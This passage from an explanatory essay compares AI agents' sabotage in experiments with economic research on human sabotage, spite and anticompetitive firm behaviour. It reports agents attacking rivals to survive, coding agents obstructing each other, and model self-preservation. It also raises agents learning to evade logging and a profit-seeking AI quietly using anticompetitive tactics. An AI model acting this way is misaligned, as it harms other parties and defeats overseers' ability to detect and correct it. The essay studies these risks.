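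The survival trials fit this explanation less well. Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area, and warned them that stepping into the poison would soon kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which killed its neighbour in half of the food trials, went into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which never attacked, refused in two thirds of its trials. If agents killed because they valued their own survival highly, Gemini 2.5 Pro should have been the more likely of the two to avoid the poison. Perhaps it valued survival only when it had no other task, in which case its attacks came from the situation rather than from a stable drive.

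Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned from human writing to put survival first, since that writing is full of people making such choices. One agent's message before attacking sounds like a line from a story: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." GPT-4o attacked less often in the "game" version, and they also take this as a sign that its attacks reflected a real survival instinct. But an agent that was copying stories could also attack less often in that version, because the extra sentence changes which kind of story it seems to be in.

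Imitation also doesn't explain why GPT-4o usually attacked while GPT-4.1 never did, since both probably learned from much of the same human writing. The further training that developers give their models may account for some of the difference. Huang and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained Qwen3.5-27B on examples meant to correct its self-preservation, its bias towards AI and its habit of flattering users. Its average failure rate across all their scenarios fell from 32% to 25%. Those scenarios covered much more than competition, so the result doesn't show how much less the model would attack a rival.

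The wording of the instructions matters too. Masumori and Ikegami listed "attack and kill" among the possible actions, just as Gathering included the beam. They found similar behaviour in preliminary tests with milder verbs, but the option was still on the list. Zhou and colleagues told some agents to be selfish, and Huang and colleagues mentioned shutting competitors down. Anthropic's codebase experiment is stronger evidence in this respect, because the agents had ordinary programming tools and nobody had suggested using them against one another. Anthropic did create the conflict by giving the agents incompatible tasks, but two users of the same system could do that by accident.

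Finally, the agents may attack because they mistake others' work for hostility. Anthropic attributes the worst escalation to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. They mistook changes made by agents with a different assignment for deliberate obstruction, and their response gave those agents a good reason to see them as hostile. This differs from Schelling's reciprocal fear, in which each side understands the danger and worries about being attacked first, because these agents misunderstood what had already happened.

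Newer models may make this mistake less often, or at least recover from it sooner. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. In another test, groups of four agents had to make a choice that depended on facts known to only some of them. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. Rivals that are better at judging one another's claims should more easily believe an honest explanation and agree to a truce.

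But the conflict would remain even if the three agents understood one another, because the program can't run in three languages and at least two agents have to fail at their task. A simple way to test whether misunderstanding is the main cause of the attacks would be to tell each agent at the start that the others have different instructions. If it is, most of the attacks should disappear. If they continue, the incompatible goals are the more likely cause.

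## What people and firms do when they can harm competitors

Economists studied sabotage among people long before anyone studied it among artificial agents. Most of their evidence comes from laboratory experiments, because people who sabotage colleagues at work usually hide it. Experimenters can set the prize for winning and how much an attack costs, then count the attacks.

### Larger prizes, more sabotage

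Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, created firms of four students. One student, the manager, chose whether to pay the other three the same or hold a tournament, in which the worker with the highest output got a larger prize. The workers then decided how much effort to put into their own output and how much to sabotage each other. Each unit of sabotage lowered both colleagues' output by one. Luck could raise or lower each worker's output by up to 60 units. The groups stayed together for 30 rounds, and 336 students took part in the experiment's five versions.

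Effort and sabotage both cost the workers money, and each extra unit cost more than the last. With a prize gap of Δ, workers who wanted only to maximise their winnings would have chosen 7Δ/24 units of effort and Δ/12 units of sabotage. They would have chosen 56 units of effort and 16 of sabotage at the largest gap, 192, and none of either when pay was equal.

The students increased both as the gap grew, as Lazear's theory predicts, but by less than half as much as this calculation implies. They also engaged in some sabotage under equal pay, when it could only lose them money. In the basic version of the experiment, sabotage averaged 5.7 units under equal pay and 11.0 in tournaments.

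Sabotage cancelled most of the extra effort that tournaments produced. Average effort was 24.9 units under equal pay and 37.9 in tournaments, but output rose only from 13.6 to 16.0, because each worker lost about 22 units to sabotage by colleagues in a tournament and about 11 otherwise. The managers chose the contracts, so groups that held more tournaments may have differed in other ways. Managers seem to have noticed the problem, since they held tournaments about 85% of the time when workers could not sabotage each other and 59% of the time when they could.

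At work, people are more likely to belittle a colleague's results than to destroy them. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007), 160 students in groups of eight prepared letters and addressed envelopes by hand for 30 minutes. Each student then counted everyone else's envelopes and rated their quality, and a postal worker made an independent assessment. Students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournaments, the best of the eight also won $25. One kind of tournament used only the supervisor's assessment, while the other averaged it with the students' reports on one another.

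| Average per student | No bonus | Tournament, supervisor decides | Tournament, colleagues' reports count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes completed | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted for quality by colleagues | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The bonus raised output when the supervisor alone decided who got it. When colleagues' reports counted, students completed fewer envelopes than they did with no bonus, and this happened before anyone had lied. They probably expected to lose out to dishonest reports. Only 60% thought others would count their work correctly, and the fall in output disappeared once Carpenter and colleagues accounted for these expectations. But students reported their expectations at the end of the session, so some answers may reflect how it had gone.

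A student who cared only about the bonus would have reported zero envelopes for every rival. Only nine of roughly 280 reports gave a count of zero, and a little under half of the counts were accurate. Most of the dishonesty was milder. Students gave rivals low marks for quality, which are easier to defend than a wrong count, and they were harshest on those who had produced more than they had.

The bonus also affected reports that could not change anyone's pay. In the tournament that the supervisor decided, students credited their rivals with about one envelope fewer than the postal worker did, although this gap could be due to chance. Without a bonus, they credited them with slightly more than the postal worker did.

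There is less evidence from real workplaces. Carpenter and colleagues cite Drago and Garvey's (1998) survey of Australian manufacturing, which found that workers helped one another less when promotion brought larger rewards. Refusing to help is a weak form of sabotage, and the survey relied on workers' own accounts of their colleagues.

### Football and judo

Sport provides better records because referees write down many of the offences. In the 1990s, football leagues raised the value of a win from two points to three and left a draw at one, which doubled the gap between winning and drawing. In *Sabotage in Tournaments: Making the Beautiful Game a Bit Less Beautiful* (2006), Garicano and Palacios-Huerta studied the effect on Spanish teams. They used shots and the number of forwards as signs of productive effort, and yellow cards and the number of defenders as signs of sabotage. To separate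 the rule's effect from that of other changes in the game, they compared the teams' league matches with their matches in a competition whose rewards had not changed.

Teams put more effort into both scoring and dirty play, but according to Carpenter and colleagues' summary, the two cancelled out and scoring did not change. This resembles the laboratory result, in which tournaments produced much more effort but little more output. The measures are rough. A team that fields an extra defender may only be protecting a lead, which is ordinary play. Harbring and Irlenbusch add that nobody can observe what a team gives up by fouling or exactly what it hopes to gain.

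A scoring change in judo reduced the penalty for sabotage but left the prize unchanged. Fighters can break up an opponent's attack in an unsporting way, and after the change, their first minor offence no longer gave the opponent any points. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Evidence from a Natural Experiment*, studied world championship matches and found more sabotage when the penalty was lower. Contest models predict that both the penalty and the prize affect sabotage.

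### Harm that earns nothing

It is harder to explain why the students on equal pay used sabotage, because they paid to hurt colleagues and received nothing for it. *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2013) examined this behaviour with 585 students in France. Groups of three decoded numbers into letters for two minutes at a time and received the same wage however much they did. Their average score rose from 23.2 to 28.8 when they knew they would see their rank.

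In one version, students could then give up 5% of that period's wage to take one point off a colleague's score. About 7% did so in any one period, but 35% did so at least once in ten periods. These shares rose to 14% and 51% when the screen showed a gold medal beside the best performer and a donkey hat beside the worst. Students who sabotaged a colleague typically spent a fifth to a quarter of that period's wage doing so.

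In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, students who bought points against their colleagues mostly targeted whoever ranked just above them or had the same score. In another version, students could buy points for themselves at the same price. Without the medals and hats, they bought about twice as many points for themselves as students in the other version bought against their colleagues. This fits the contest models, which suggest that contestants will favor improving their own score when an attack hits only one of two rivals. With the medals and hats, that preference disappeared. The students therefore seem to have treated rank as a prize and pursued it fairly sensibly.

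Other experiments remove the ranking too. Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, put 40 students at Tilburg University into anonymous pairs. The students earned money by rating magazine advertisements, and after each round they could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings. Destruction was free and brought them nothing. Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions when their partner could see what they had done, and in 39.4% when a random loss also hit the partner's earnings and hid who was responsible.

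With only 20 pairs, the exact percentages mean little, but later studies have found the same behaviour. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews this later research. It cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Karakostas and colleagues, in which people destroyed others' income about 30% of the time when they could, and destroyed about 20% of the maximum amount. It also describes a comparison between real and imaginary money, in which people destroyed slightly less with real money but otherwise made similar choices.

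Scarcity may make this behaviour more common. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, ran a version with 120 herders in southern Namibia. Half lived where the land produces 400 to 800 kilograms of plant growth per hectare, and half where it produces less than 100. The two groups spoke the same language, followed the same religion and lived mainly from livestock. The difference in pasture comes from the soil, and newcomers need permission to settle, so spiteful people are unlikely to have moved to the poorer land.

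Each herder had 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a day's wage, and could pay one of them to destroy five of an anonymous partner's. They played only once. In the poorer area 24 of 60 herders paid to do so, compared with 14 of 60 in the richer area. This gap of ten people is weak evidence, because a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in twelve. But the difference persisted when Prediger and colleagues adjusted for herd size and other characteristics of the herders.

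In a separate experiment, the two groups contributed similar shares of their money, 47% and 45%, to a fund that benefited everyone, so scarcity had apparently not made people less willing to cooperate. Prediger and colleagues suggest that herders cooperate when they can gain jointly, and act spitefully when they can't and fear falling behind.

### Spite, rank or fear?

The herders gained no money or pasture from destroying their partners' dollars, so the default view, which explains harm by what the attacker gains, does not account for their attacks. In the earlier formula, *s* + *kd* + *pL* − *c*, the resources gained, *s*, are zero. *pL* is also zero, because both herders chose at the same moment and never played again, so an attack could not prevent one by the partner. An attack cost the attacker one dollar (*c* = 1) and the partner five (*d* = 5), so it was worthwhile only if *k* was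 above 0.2. A herder who attacked would have had to value the partner's five-dollar loss at more than one dollar of their own, or enjoy the act itself.

Jeon and Mago distinguish several motives for harming someone. A person may want to be better off than the other, enjoy the act itself, enjoy the amount of damage, or want to retaliate for unkindness. Abbink and Sadrieh doubt that people's comparisons with their partners explain their results, because those who started with less did not destroy more. They also mention "pre-emptive retaliation", in which someone expects an attack and responds to it in advance.

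The herders' answers fit that last explanation. Three quarters expected no harm, but 81% of those who expected it destroyed their partner's money. However, people who want to destroy something may assume that others do too, or may say so to excuse themselves. Some also destroyed money without expecting any harm, 22% in the poorer area and 7% in the richer one.

Fear has a much larger effect when an attack protects the attacker. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Abbink and de Haan (2014) in which partners built up earnings over several rounds. At any point a player could pay to "deactivate" the other, which destroyed the partner's savings and ability to strike back. Nobody did this when only one player had the option, but when both had it, the rate of destruction was 77.8%, mostly in the first round. Pairs that got through the first round without an attack were much less likely to attack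 later.

Simunovic and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern in a one-round game. About half of the participants struck first when both could, compared with 4% when only one could. When offered a shield, most of those who had chosen to strike took it instead. Most of these attackers therefore wanted safety, which supports the argument that agents without ill will can fight to pre-empt an attack.

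Spite could still explain some of these results. In two other experiments that Jeon and Mago review, 11% and 15.5% of people harmed a partner who could do nothing to them. The claim about goal-directed systems covers people who attack first out of fear, but not people who destroy a harmless stranger's money. Such destruction shows that people are sometimes nasty, but it is weak evidence about whether harming rivals is an efficient step towards other goals.

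Hardship can also give people a material reason to harm one another. Prediger and colleagues cite Miguel's 2005 study of rural Tanzania, where murders of elderly women accused of witchcraft rose after droughts and floods ruined harvests. The killers were usually relatives, and the victims came from poor households that then had one fewer person to feed.

### Raising a rival's costs

A firm's owners receive its profits whatever its competitors earn, so its payoff is mostly absolute. It can still gain from a rival's difficulties, because some of the rival's customers will switch to it. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a firm can benefit from making a rival's product more expensive to produce, even if the rival stays in business. For example, it can sign an exclusive contract with the best supplier or support a regulation that the rival will find harder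 to meet.

In the earlier example, firms A and B each made 30 units of the same product at a cost of 10 per unit and earned 900. Suppose A signs up the cheapest supplier, and B's cost per unit rises to 22. B then does best to make only 22 units, A expands to 34, and the price rises from 40 to 44. A's profit rises to 1,156 and B's falls to 484. The contract is worthwhile for A if it costs less than 256.

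A can even benefit from a rule that raises its own costs. If a new standard adds 3 to A's cost per unit and 12 to B's, A's profit rises from 900 to 1,024, and customers pay 45 instead of 40. In this example, A gains as long as B's cost per unit rises by more than twice as much as A's.

Salop and Scheffman contrasted raising a rival's costs with a price war, in which a firm loses money now in the hope of recovering it once the rival has gone. A firm that raises its rival's costs can profit immediately and doesn't need to outlast the rival. The strategy is also hard to distinguish from ordinary business, since firms have innocent reasons to want a reliable supplier or a higher safety standard.

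### Buying a rival instead of ruining it

John McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, argued that firms have little reason to ruin their rivals because they can buy them. He studied John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, which many people believed had built its monopoly by selling below cost until its competitors failed. McGee read the record of the trial that led to the company's break-up in 1911 and concluded that it had mostly bought its competitors on terms they accepted.

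His reasoning resembles Fearon's argument about war. If a large firm sells 900 units and a small one sells 100, and both lose a dollar on each, the large firm loses nine times as much. If the small firm goes bankrupt, somebody else may buy its factory cheaply and reopen it. Both firms could avoid these losses by agreeing at the start on a sale of the small firm to the large one.

Critics have answered that the law may forbid buying a rival, and that a firm known to pay well for its competitors will attract new ones that hope to be bought. A price war against one rival can also lower the price of buying the next. Malcolm Burns (1986), in *Predatory Pricing and the Acquisition Cost of Competitors*, studied 43 firms that the American Tobacco Company bought between 1891 and 1906. He estimated that its alleged price wars had significantly lowered what it paid, even for firms that sold without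 a price war. A price war that loses $9 million is profitable overall if it saves the firm $1 million on each of ten later purchases.

Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, reexamined the trial record McGee had used and found considerable evidence of the price cutting he doubted. McGee's argument still explains why a firm with a single rival would rather buy it than fight it, but the argument is weaker when a firm expects to face many rivals and wants to frighten later ones.

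Even a friendly purchase can destroy what the rival was building. Suppose A expects to earn 100 from the only drug for a disease, while B must spend another 20 to finish developing a second drug. If both firms sell their drugs, competition will leave each with 35. B's project is then worth 15 to B but would cost A 65, so both gain if A buys it for any price between 15 and 65. If A would earn only 110 in total from owning both drugs, finishing the second would cost 20 and add 10, so A buys the project and closes it.

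*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) used data on more than 16,000 drug projects to look for cases where a company bought a potential competitor's project to shut it down. Companies were less likely to continue a project they had bought if the drug overlapped with one they already sold, especially if they faced little other competition. The paper estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were "killer acquisitions". These purchases also clustered just below the size at which American law requires companies to report a deal to the competition authorities. Innocent reasons for closing a project, such as poor results, would not explain the clustering.

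In these cases the rival benefits, because it receives more from the buyer than the project was worth to it. Patients bear the loss, since they get one drug instead of two and pay a monopoly price for it. The competitors bargained instead of fighting, as the settlement argument predicts, but their bargain was to take a product away from everyone else.

### What reduces the harm

The laboratory studies tested several ways to discourage attacks. The first three rows of the table come from Harbring and Irlenbusch, and the other two come from Jeon and Mago.

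| Change | Harm without the change | Harm with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the act "sabotage", on equal pay | 5.7 units | 2.3 units |
| Calling the act "sabotage", in tournaments | 11.0 units | 9.9 units |
| Letting the manager and workers exchange messages | 9.5 units | 4.4 units |
| Letting the victim see who did it, in a game played once | 25.8% of people | 10% of people |
| Deciding alone instead of in a group | 13% | 4% |

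Students used less sabotage when the instructions called it "sabotage", mainly when they had nothing to gain from it. When everyone was paid equally, they used less than half as much. In tournaments, where sabotage could win them a prize, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. These instructions also described the players as an employer and employees, so the word "sabotage" may not account for the whole effect.

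Messages affected effort and sabotage partly by changing the contracts managers chose. Managers who could talk with their workers chose equal pay 60% of the time, compared with 29% for those who could not, and their workers responded with more effort. The effect of talking on effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, when there were no later rounds to consider. This fits the view that rivals can keep a bargain as long as breaking it would hurt them later.

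Smaller prize gaps also reduce sabotage, but they reduce effort too. When everyone was paid more, workers tried harder but sabotaged just as much, perhaps because they could thank the manager either by trying harder or by giving up sabotage, and only trying harder also improved their chances of winning.

People do less harm when others can tell who is responsible. In Abbink and Sadrieh's repeated game, open destruction could bring revenge in the next round, and they think fear of revenge explains why it faded. Even in a game played only once, where revenge is impossible, fewer people destroyed money when the victim would know, so shame or concern about their image probably matters too. Bauer and colleagues (2024) studied more than 10,000 people and found that they did more harm in groups than alone, which the researchers attribute to shared responsibility. The effect shrank when others could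 observe each person's choice or the group had to discuss its reasons.

Charness and colleagues blurred the ranking by giving students only an approximate score for each colleague, up to two points too high or too low, but the students sabotaged about as often as before. A larger error might have had more effect, since students could still tell fairly well who was ahead.

They also found that students were less likely to sabotage people from their own school, but more likely to buy points to outdo them. Group identity can also make people more likely to harm each other when it divides them. Jeon and Mago describe an American experiment with more than 400 participants, in which people destroyed more of a stranger's income when they learned the stranger's politics.

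The simplest remedy in these studies was to remove the opportunity to harm rivals. Students' output was a fifth higher when the supervisor alone decided their pay than when their reports on rivals could affect it. Penalties also help, as long as they cover the harmful act. Judo fighters took advantage of an offence that was no longer penalized, and drug companies appear to have kept their acquisitions just small enough to avoid antitrust review.

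### How far this applies to artificial agents

An artificial agent that maximises its reward should respond to a larger prize at least as strongly as the students did. Their sabotage increased by only half as much as predicted for pure money-maximisers, and few of them reported zero envelopes for their rivals, although no other report would have earned them more. An agent with no scruples about lying would have reported zero every time. But it would not have sabotaged anyone when pay was equal, or destroyed other people's money when it gained nothing by doing so. The human results may therefore understate the danger from such an agent when harm is profitable and overstate it when harm is not.

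The apple-collecting agents that Hughes and colleagues trained destroyed a neighbour's apples only when their reward included envy. A developer can leave envy out of the reward, but guilt will also be missing unless someone adds it.

The first-strike experiments probably apply to more than people, since an agent doesn't have to feel fear to act on an estimate that its rival will attack. Its behavior depends on how it forms that estimate. The players who survived the first round had learned something about their partner, while Anthropic's coding agents assumed early on that the others were obstructing them on purpose. A shield should also work for agents that want only to protect themselves, because it keeps them safe without requiring them to attack their rival or trust it.

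Remedies that rely on conscience or embarrassment are less certain to work. An agent that cares only about reward will not care whether the victim knows who did it, unless that knowledge lowers its reward. Developers can create this link by logging what each agent does and penalising the sabotage they find. These penalties would also teach the agent to avoid detection, so the logs have to capture most of what happens.

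Language models complicate this comparison because they learned from text by people who feel envy and guilt. Whether or not a model feels anything, it may respond to the word "sabotage" much as a student does, or apologize to a colleague it has locked out. It may also imitate resentment, and later training can strengthen either response. Researchers can therefore use the results for people to design experiments on these models, but those results are a poor substitute for the experiments.

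Firms may be the closest human parallel to an agent with one measurable goal. The firm in Salop and Scheffman's model has no grudge against its competitor, and the drug companies paid their competitors generously. An AI system that a company instructs to raise its profits could find the same exclusive contracts and small acquisitions without being trained to be hostile, and each step might look like normal business to the people who approve it.
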